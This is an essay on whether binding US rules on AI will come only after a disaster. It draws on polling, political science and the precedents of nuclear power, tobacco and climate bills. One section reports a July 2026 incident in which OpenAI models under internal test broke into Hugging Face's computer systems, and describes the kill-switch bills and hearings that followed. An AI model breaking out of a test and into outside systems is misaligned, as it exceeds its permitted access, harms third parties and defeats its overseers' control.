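# Tobacco, nuclear power, climate and privacy as precedents for regulating AI

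## The argument that AI regulation must wait for a disaster

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want rules for artificial intelligence (AI), but few voters choose a candidate on that basis. Some commentators conclude from this and from history that binding rules will come only after an AI disaster. Federal regulators tightened oversight of nuclear power after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Tobacco, greenhouse gases and the trade in personal data caused alarm for decades without a comparable accident, and the rules came late, only in part, or not at all. Other writers accept this history but draw a different lesson from it, or think AI differs too much from the earlier cases for the comparison to be very useful.

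People who worry about AI often speak of a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to show a danger but short of catastrophe. The nearest term in political science is "focusing event", a sudden, visible and harmful event that puts a problem on the political agenda. A warning shot is not a focusing event if it alarms engineers but nobody else hears about it.

### Support, intensity and salience

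A voter can favour a policy and feel strongly about it without ever basing their vote on it. Support is the share of people who favour the policy when asked, and intensity is how strongly they feel. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, defines salience as an issue's rank among the problems that people think important.

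Data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, show the difference between opposing something strongly and voting on it. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports for the polling company Gallup that seven in ten Americans oppose such a building near them and that 48% oppose it strongly. But when Gallup asked registered voters in October 2026 about their vote for Congress, 30% rated data-centre construction extremely important to it, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

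Support for regulating AI is broad. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September 2026, 91% considered AI guardrails important and 86% backed independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults the same week. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought the technology was moving too quickly (76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans) and 8% too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

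Respondents can agree with statements like these without giving anything up, and they agree less when pollsters ask who should act. Fox News found in December 2025 that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but 28% would leave oversight to the tech industry, 26% to the states and 24% to Congress. Neither party has a clear lead on the issue. In Labow's figures, 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% say that neither can do a good job. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies. So a voter who wants AI rules has no obvious candidate to support.

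AI's rank among voting issues depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In AP-NORC's poll of October 8–12, 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes. Respondents could name several issues, and 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. The economy also led the other big October polls. The economy, health care and Iran topped Gallup's list (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Pew found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, 73% the future of democracy and 68% health care (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*).

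Surveys that make respondents choose between issues are the better guide here, because voting also requires a choice, and few respondents choose AI. In a July 2026 survey published by the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% of voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% put it second, while 45% put the cost of living first or second. In May, Navigator Research (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts what Congress should make its top priority, and 1% picked AI. For *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026), Pew Research Center asked voters, without giving them a list, which one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. AI was not among the answers given by at least 4% of them.

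Repeated polling questions suggest that the salience of AI is barely rising. In October 2025, the polling firm Echelon Insights (2025) asked about the biggest and second-biggest issues, offering 15 named issues that did not include AI. The list included AI by April 2026, when Puck recorded a combined 3% naming it as the biggest or second-biggest issue. The figure was 4% in July, but a one-point change could easily be chance. The addition of AI to the list is probably stronger evidence that its salience is rising.

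Opinion about data centres has moved much faster. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters dislike officials who support building data centres in their area, and only 8% like them for it. The presenter introducing PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms* said that data centres could be a defining issue in some races. But a voter angry about noise, water and electricity bills wants a zoning decision, and it is unclear whether that anger would turn into support for safety rules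 for AI models.

### Why a politician may ignore a majority

These polls show low-salience majority support, meaning that most people favour a policy when asked but few would change their vote over it. A small invented electorate shows why such support may not influence a politician.

In a hypothetical electorate of 100 voters, 75 favour a rule on AI, 15 oppose it and 10 have no view. Only 2 of the supporters and 3 of the opponents would switch their vote over the rule; everyone else votes on other grounds. If one candidate backs the rule and the other opposes it, the first wins 2 of those five votes and the second wins 3. Opposing the rule therefore wins more votes, even though supporters outnumber opponents five to one.

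The result depends on the size of each group multiplied by the share of it that will act, which is 2 of the 75 supporters (under 3%) and 3 of the 15 opponents (20%). If just two more supporters came to care enough, backing the rule would win 4 votes to 3, without anyone changing their mind about the rule itself. A focusing event is supposed to produce this kind of shift.

The calculation leaves out donors, party leaders and politicians' own convictions. It also assumes that politicians know which voters care about AI, and most of their advisers seem to think that few do. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which issues would matter most to voters in November. Six per cent put AI or data centres in the top three, while 93% put inflation and the cost of living in the top three.

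Political scientists have measured how often majorities lose in this way. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips used national surveys to estimate public support in each state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care, education and law enforcement, and compared the estimates with state policy. Policy matched the majority's wish only about half the time. Greater support did make a policy more likely, and salience was among the strongest influences on whether the majority prevailed. The findings give some support to both sides of the argument about AI. Large majorities often fail to get what they want, especially when an issue gets little attention, but they can still win on such issues.

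In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid no attention. They had the advantage in lobbying and expertise, because politicians defer to people who know a technical subject. Those advantages shrink once an issue becomes prominent, because politicians can then lose votes by deferring.

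AI looks like a strong case for Culpepper's account, because the companies that build the systems also employ many of the people who understand them. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing earlier work by the political scientist Jason Barabas, argue that elites and institutions settle the issues that the public ranks low, and that US policy will favour the industry by default unless many people mobilise. They also point to new political action committees that aim to elect legislators opposed to AI regulation. In the invented electorate, such money would give the 3 opponents more influence than 3 people would otherwise have.

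### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the argument runs:

1. In past cases, public support without salience brought no binding rules.
2. Disasters did bring them.
3. AI is like those cases.
4. Therefore binding rules on AI will wait for a disaster.

The second premise combines the claim that binding regulation does not come without a disaster (necessity) with the claim that a disaster brings effective regulation (sufficiency). The conclusion depends only on necessity. But anyone who hopes for a warning shot is also relying on sufficiency, since a disaster that didn't lead to effective regulation would only cause harm.

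A binding rule passed without a prior disaster is evidence against the necessity claim, and a disaster that left the law unchanged, or changed it without making anyone safer, is evidence against the sufficiency claim. Few people would say that either claim always holds, so the version worth testing is that binding rules seldom come without a disaster and usually follow one.

The strength of the claim that regulation requires a disaster depends heavily on what counts as regulation. Binding regulation means rules enforceable by law, which includes state laws but excludes companies' voluntary commitments, however detailed. Congress can override state laws on the same subject (preemption), so a person who expects that to happen may care only about federal law. The claim is easier to defend if only acts of Congress count than if a California or New York statute does too. It is harder still to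 defend outside the United States, because the European Union adopted its AI Act, a binding and wide-ranging law, without an AI disaster to prompt it. The claim therefore has to be about American politics in particular.

"Disaster" also needs a careful definition. Some harm or scandal precedes almost every law, so if each one can be called a disaster after the fact, no case could disprove the claim that regulation must wait for a disaster. To be testable, the claim must count only events that were sudden, visible and large enough that people would have recognised them as disasters before any law followed.

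### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument comes second-hand from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the author of a leading textbook on AI. Russell has described private conversations with the heads of AI companies. He told an audience in New Delhi that one of them thought the outlook so grim that the best case would be a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", after the 1986 reactor accident in Soviet Ukraine. The reason, as quoted in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, was that such a disaster "would get governments to regulate."

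The unnamed executive was making both claims, because a terrible accident can be the best case only if governments will not act without one (necessity) and will act after one (sufficiency). The story is weak evidence, since it is one person's forecast retold by another. It does show that someone with a great deal of inside knowledge had given up on ordinary politics. Russell does not seem to have given up. In the same remarks, he urged governments to look at the risks now and set an acceptable level for each. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him calling governments' inaction "a total dereliction of duty", which implies that they could have acted without a disaster.

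In *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* (2026), a Financial Times columnist is gloomier than the executive and cites precedents in which regulation came slowly. Eunice Newton Foote, an American scientist, showed in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet. British scientists showed in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer, and smoking has legally killed hundreds of millions of people since. Governments are only now starting to regulate social media, mainly for children, about two decades after it spread. In each case people took a long time to see the harm and longer to attempt cautious rules, which companies then fought.

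The rest of the column is about how little attention the public pays to AI. People encounter AI as consumers and find its effects on society hard to think about. Most news outlets neglect it. In 2023 more than a thousand executives and experts called for a pause in AI development, but their appeal "never became an electoral issue anywhere". In one month Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, drew a third as many Google searches as the footballer Mo Salah.

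This supports the first premise but not the second, because the columnist does not predict that a disaster would bring rules. The column ends with a few AI labs deciding matters among themselves and no hope of global regulation of anything. Its examples, smoking and carbon emissions, do their damage gradually, so they show how slowly governments respond to gradual harm, but little about what governments would do if AI did its damage all at once.

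### The reply that AI belongs in a different class

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously reject the third premise. They think tobacco, nuclear power and the rest are the wrong past cases to use in forecasting AI regulation. Politicians could wait for a nuclear accident or a privacy scandal because their own lives were not at stake. A sufficiently bad AI failure could kill everyone, including politicians, and it might come without a smaller accident first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power.

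On this view, nuclear weapons are a better precedent than nuclear power. Governments understood what an atomic bomb would do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament. Advocates of this view add that concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026. They argue that job losses could create the political will to regulate AI without any loss of control over it, and that lesser incidents can also draw attention, such as the one in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

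The nuclear example shows that officials can take an unseen danger seriously on the word of experts, but it proves less than it first seems to. The American government used its early understanding of the danger to build the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union put rival disarmament plans to the United Nations in 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and still could not agree.

A second difficulty comes from Russell, who, Bove writes, told reporters that the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would throw them out. If Russell is right, these executives already believe that AI threatens their own lives, and the belief has not stopped them. A president who fears losing a race with China could end up in the same position. The reply therefore requires politicians to be frightened and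 also to expect that others will hold back.

A different objection from readers of the reply is that it assumes people reason their way to believing in the danger. These readers say most beliefs of this kind rest on emotion and shift when something visceral happens, while history moves people less and abstract prediction least. Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological support for this view. People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic), and they remember best what they can connect with their own lives. In the search data the researchers examined, interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the summits and open letters about extinction, and rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searching for a topic is far from voting on it, but a vivid harm to individuals, on a much smaller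 scale than Chernobyl, did draw the public's attention.

One of the objectors accepts the point about emotion but denies that the event has to be real, suggesting that films, games and detailed scenarios might be enough. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing opinion and policy. But they think it worked because its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many viewers had lived through the bombing of cities. Audiences for AI fiction have no comparable memories. When the same researchers tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, those about risks to jobs and children mobilised people most, and those about extinction were the least effective in every demographic group.

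## Three Mile Island and what an accident changes

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain out. A misleading light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

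Little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, estimates that the two million people living nearest received, on average, a smaller dose than a chest X-ray gives. Nobody died, but officials contradicted one another for days about how serious the accident was. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area.

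The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, and they caught the error in time. An engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors warned colleagues in writing that a repeat could damage a core, but the warning never reached the crew in Pennsylvania, and the Davis-Besse incident never became a focusing event.

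### The rules that already existed

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors only under a federal licence, three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs and made the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for safety. The rules grew stricter throughout this period. A federal court ruled in 1971 that the Atomic Energy Commission had to review each plant's environmental effects, and in 1973, after long public hearings, the commission tightened its standards for emergency cooling. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of building a unit of nuclear capacity more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, and he attributed much of the increase to new safety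 and environmental requirements.

This counts against the necessity claim, because no disaster at an American power station preceded these binding rules. The 1954 law is a poor guide to AI, though. The government had invented the technology as a weapon and owned all of it, so private companies could not enter the business until Congress wrote rules for them. AI companies never needed that permission. A better precedent is the tightening of the rules in the 1960s and 1970s, which came from lawsuits, environmental campaigners and the regulator's own engineers, who worried as reactors grew larger.

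### What changed after the accident

Public support for nuclear power fell quickly after the accident. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap (1994), in *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion*, compiled polls on whether the United States should build more nuclear plants. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans were in favour and 30% were against. Immediately afterwards, each side had about 45%. After a few months support recovered briefly, then fell again, partly because an official report on the accident brought a second wave of coverage. By 1984 nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expansion, according to an article published in early 2025 by Just Security, an online journal of law and national security.

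President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its October 1979 report, the members blamed poor training and complacency, including at the NRC, more than faulty equipment. They wanted a single administrator to replace the agency's five commissioners. Carter kept the five-member structure but replaced the chairman and gave the post more power.

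The NRC issued no new operating licences for most of a year. It then required better operator training, changes to control rooms, and emergency plans for the area around each plant. These rules were binding, and the one on emergency plans could keep a plant closed. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant. The owner finished building the plant but never ran it commercially.

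It is harder to tell how much safer the new rules made other plants. Internal NRC reports from the following years describe inspectors who failed to visit some plants or lacked the technical knowledge to see what needed fixing. The industry may have improved safety more by policing itself. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from one company to inspect another's plants and reports the results to the inspected company's chief executive. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought it worked well because every company knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. But he also thought the institute depended on the NRC, which could shut a plant whose managers ignored their peers.

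The 1979 accident partly supports the sufficiency claim. It brought binding rules within about a year, but they came from an agency that already had the power to make them. For AI, Congress might have to create a regulator first.

### Whether the accident stopped reactor building

A Just Security article cites a statistical analysis that associates the Three Mile Island accident with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. Such an association can also reflect a decline that had already started for other reasons, so it does not prove the common belief that the accident ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States.

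American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They ordered about 40 in 1973, 4 in 1975 and 2 in 1978, according to the Energy Information Administration, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, borrowing was expensive, and construction costs kept rising. In *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (2013), Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey conclude from the record of orders, cancellations and costs that the industry was in serious trouble well before the accident.

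Orders for new US reactors began to collapse in 1974, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cannot explain the collapse. The accident probably added to the delays and costs of plants already under construction, and it may help to explain why orders never recovered. Even that effect was not universal, since France opened dozens of reactors in the 1980s.

### Opposite lessons for AI

Some people who want stricter AI rules have studied the accident to learn how to use a warning shot well. They start from the fact that an accident's size does not determine how much attention it gets. Earlier American reactor accidents, including one that killed three people at an Army reactor in Idaho in 1961, caused far less alarm than Three Mile Island. After Chernobyl, the strength of public reaction across European countries did not match how much fallout each received.

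The public reaction to Three Mile Island in 1979 seems to have come mainly from what people had already seen and whom they distrusted. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. Television networks gave the accident 40% of their evening news in its first week, and journalists compared it with the film. The plant's spokesmen made reassuring statements that they then had to withdraw, which looked like a cover-up. Few people understood reactors, which seems to have made the fear worse. In a New York Times poll, 36% thought the accident could end in a mushroom cloud.

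Allies also helped anti-nuclear campaigners. Those in the United States, Finland and Germany joined larger movements or found a political party to back them, and had much more success than those in France, where public support for nuclear power was similar but the movement was isolated. The advice to AI campaigners is to shape press coverage and fiction in advance, find allies, and have detailed proposals ready, because legislators in a hurry are likely to write ineffective rules for a technology they don't understand. That is a lot to conclude from one accident, and coalition partners can also make an issue partisan. The warning about ineffective rules has the best support, given the NRC's later record.

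Just Security draws the opposite lesson, that an accident should be feared for what the public would demand afterwards. Its contributors expect that a large AI failure would destroy trust, bring "overly burdensome regulation" and let China overtake the United States. They cite Germany, which decided after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan to close all 17 of its reactors and came to depend more on Russian fossil fuels. Germany supports their argument better than the United States does, because American reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island.

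They want the government to act early but lightly by keeping its technical experts, testing the most advanced models, setting up a central system for reporting AI incidents and agreeing with companies on who does what in a crisis. Little of this would be binding regulation. But like the campaigners, they expect a disaster to move the public and want the policies worked out before one happens.

A campaigner for a pause in AI development doubts that a disaster would move the public so reliably. She asks people to imagine that an AI controlling intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients. The news would come out one hospital at a time, and early reports would blame a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the cause, many people would have lost interest or settled on another explanation, and those who accepted the findings might still disagree about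 what to do. She concludes that an event works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it means, so campaigners must still do the slow work of persuasion. Others add that a near miss is especially easy to dismiss, because some people will take it as proof that nothing bad happens rather than as a narrow escape.

Three Mile Island partly fits her account, because the film and a decade of argument had prepared the public. But a reactor accident has an obvious cause and a fixed location, and the AI accident she imagines has neither.

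Readers who agreed with her cited COVID-19, quoting a complaint that half of Americans came out of the pandemic not wanting vaccines. That is an exaggeration, since about four in five Americans took at least one dose, but the political response to the pandemic still supports her view. Kaiser Health News reported in September 2021 that at least 26 states had passed laws limiting the powers of public-health officials. The pandemic killed hundreds of thousands of Americans in its first year, yet many of those officials ended up with less authority than before, which is strong evidence against any simple version of the sufficiency claim.

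### The Hugging Face incident

AI had its own warning in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal test broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. Nobody was hurt, so the response can show whether a warning is enough to bring binding rules, but not what Congress would do after mass casualties.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill would require developers of the largest AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and developers that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems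 that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and whose operators earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

The bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems offered to outside customers and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). But the July breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the law should cover development and testing, because that is where the danger arose.

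In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it.

The Senate has not passed a bill either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI proposals in mid-September: a kill-switch bill from the Republican John Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from the Republican Josh Hawley. None had a date for a vote. Kennedy's bill would have let the companies control the switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for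 checking prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as further delay. After the 1979 accident the study did come first, but the NRC could act on it without waiting for Congress.

Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*) and chaired a subcommittee hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes senators who took the danger seriously but disagreed about the downsides of acting on it. Sam Altman of OpenAI declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots."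 Hawley suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that China would gain if American companies slowed down. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors its internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

Voters gave Congress little reason to hurry. In AP-NORC's October poll, three months after the incident, AI still ranked far behind the economy.

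### Hype and the wrong remedy

Passing a bill quickly could also produce the wrong law. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argues that OpenAI advertised its product when it described its own failure as a case of models too capable to contain. A kill switch would address that problem, but she thinks the evidence pointed to an ordinary company that had weakened its own safeguards and set up its test badly, with no outside oversight and no clear liability for the harm. She would instead require incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards and liability rules. She also warns that countries find it very hard to replace a form of regulation once they have chosen it, even when it clearly works poorly.

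The exemption for structured testing is good evidence for her view, because it means a bill written in response to the incident may miss the failure behind it. But she overstates Congress's focus on kill switches. The Lieu–Moran bill also includes incident reporting, and Hawley's main proposal at the hearing was liability.

Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, has not pressed for sweeping new laws. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called in August for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but was wary of a government kill switch, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* that by September he thought existing cybersecurity laws were probably enough. The two positions are slightly in tension, since mandatory reporting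 would probably need a new law.

A court may soon test how far existing law applies to AI agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's AI agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Liu that current laws might apply but that a clearer one would be better. Criminal statutes often require proof of what a person intended, which is difficult to establish when software acted on its own.

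### What followed the incident and what it caused

Some of the federal activity after July had begun earlier. Klonick notes that in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. This legally enforceable action on AI came before the Hugging Face incident, so it counts against the necessity claim, but it was an order to one company under a law written for other purposes, not a general rule. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI that would also preempt some state rules, grew out of a draft published in June, so the incident may have helped it advance but did not create it. The Kill Switch Act has the clearest link to the incident, though its sponsors probably had much of the text ready before OpenAI's announcement.

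The federal measure that is furthest along is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies agreed with President Trump and signed on 29 September. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

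The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but the timing alone doesn't show that the incident caused it. Outside auditors are close to what Klonick asked for, and they could examine testing inside the companies, which the Kill Switch Act largely doesn't cover. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that such inspections can work when they are backed by a regulator that can close a plant. The accord gives no agency that power over an AI company, so a company could break its promise to meet the December deadline without violating any law.

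## Tobacco and climate: harm without a single disaster

Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year by the usual federal estimate, or roughly 1,300 a day. A single accident that killed 1,300 people would be in the news for months. But no single day of smoking deaths becomes a focusing event, because the deaths happen in thousands of different places, at about the same rate every day, and from diseases that also kill people who never smoked.

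No one can say for certain which deaths smoking caused. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 smokers die of heart disease, compared with 100 of every 1,000 similar people who don't smoke. Smoking then killed about 100 of the 200, but no doctor can tell which 100. The harm can be seen only by comparing the two groups. Greg Wilson (2026), in *Regulation Works*, points out that leaded petrol did its damage in the same way. It lowered the intelligence of a generation of children, though no single tank of fuel measurably injured anyone, and the companies escaped liability because courts wanted a direct cause.

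Wilson, a software engineer, also describes a similar harm that came all at once. Londoners had breathed coal smoke for centuries, but in December 1952 cold air trapped it over the city for four days, and at least 4,000 people died. The government first blamed influenza and admitted the link to the smoke only under pressure from members of Parliament, but the Clean Air Act followed in 1956. British researchers had linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1950, yet British television carried cigarette advertisements until 1965.

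### Fifteen years or fifty-nine

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung-cancer patients in London hospitals were much more likely to be smokers than other patients. American researchers published a similar finding the same year. How long the United States then took to regulate tobacco depends on what counts as regulation.

| Step | Year | Years after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
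| Surgeon General's report on smoking | 1964 | 14 |
| Federal law requiring warnings on packets | 1965 | 15 |
| Federal law banning cigarette advertising on television and radio | 1970 | 20 |
| Minnesota's statewide limits on smoking in public places | 1975 | 25 |
| California's ban in most indoor workplaces | 1995 | 45 |
| Settlement between 46 states and the largest manufacturers | 1998 | 48 |
| Federal law giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco | 2009 | 59 |

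The 1964 report was not binding. It called for "appropriate remedial action" but left politicians to decide what that meant, as the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* explains. The first binding federal rule came a year later, and it was weak enough for the companies to accept. Packets had to warn that smoking "may be hazardous", but the same law stopped states from requiring a stronger warning and temporarily stopped the Federal Trade Commission from requiring one in advertisements. The first federal rule on what goes into a cigarette came in 2009.

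By the time the FDA gained authority over tobacco, the share of American adults who smoked had already fallen by half, from about 42% in 1965 to about 21%. Earlier measures and decades of bad publicity evidently did much to reduce smoking.

### What moved tobacco policy

Americans accepted fairly quickly that smoking causes cancer. The share who believed it rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, according to Gallup polls cited by the National Library of Medicine. But accepting the science did not mean supporting any particular law, as Congress found in 1998.

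In April 1998, 81% of adults favoured a national policy to reduce smoking among children, according to a poll commissioned by an advocacy group and described in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Industry Opposition Strengthens Support For National Tobacco Control Legislation* (1998). A bill from Senator John McCain would have raised the price of a packet of cigarettes by $1.10 and given the FDA authority over tobacco. Robert Blendon and John Young of Harvard found that support for the bill was below 60% in every survey, according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO*. People disliked the size of the tax and the growth of government, and doubted that the bill would achieve much. Blendon and Young concluded that senators who voted against it risked little backlash. In June, 57 senators voted to move the bill forward, three short of the 60 it needed.

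Much of the gap between those polls probably comes from differences in what people were asked. The campaign's question was about a goal, while McCain's bill also had a cost. Quinnipiac's question about AI guardrails was also about a goal.

Litigation succeeded where the bill had failed. For decades the companies had beaten individual smokers in court by arguing that each had chosen to take the risk. In 1994 Mississippi instead sued them for the cost of treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Because it was claiming the total cost, the state did not have to show which patients smoking had harmed. Other states copied this legal answer to the problem of statistical harm. In the 1998 settlement the companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, restrict marketing to minors and close the organisations they had used to spread doubt.

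Disclosed documents made the lawsuits much more dangerous to the industry. In 1994 someone sent about 4,000 pages from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The documents showed that the company had known for decades that nicotine was addictive. Cities and states also restricted smoking indoors to protect non-smokers, who had not chosen the risk. Wilson thinks none of these pressures would have been enough alone. The record supports him, since the settlement left the industry in business and health campaigns had struggled for years against its advertising budgets.

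The FDA claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress granted that authority in the 2009 law, with the support of Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* describes that law as the last significant federal expansion of tobacco control. No disaster preceded any step in the table, so tobacco counts against the necessity claim. It also shows that strong rules can take a very long time when there is no disaster.

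### Climate bills in Congress

Greenhouse gases present the same difficulty on a larger scale, since emitters and the people harmed may live on different continents and in different centuries. American voters have mostly supported action without giving it priority. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll in June 2009, three-quarters wanted the federal government to regulate greenhouse gases. But in a Pew survey that January, global warming ranked last among 20 possible priorities for the president and Congress, with 30% calling it a top priority, against 85% for the economy.

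The House of Representatives passed a climate bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. It would have capped total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The Senate never voted on it, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on a comparable bill in July 2010.

Low salience was only one cause of the bill's failure. The Senate's rules required 60 votes to end debate. Democrats held 60 seats for some months, but several of their senators came from states that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry, and 44 House Democrats had already voted no. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, put more weight on public pressure in *Naming the Problem* (2013). She argued that environmental groups had bargained with big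 companies in Washington while opponents organised Republican voters, who could punish a senator for compromising.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 helps separate these causes. Climate was still a low priority for most voters, the parties were further apart than in 2009, and no Republican in Congress voted for the act. It passed anyway because Democrats used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, and the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. This suggests the 60-vote rule mattered a great deal in 2010. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the policy had changed too. The 2022 act mostly paid people and companies to use clean energy, and subsidies provoke less opposition than a cap does. Little of it was binding regulation, apart from a charge on methane leaks from oil and gas operations.

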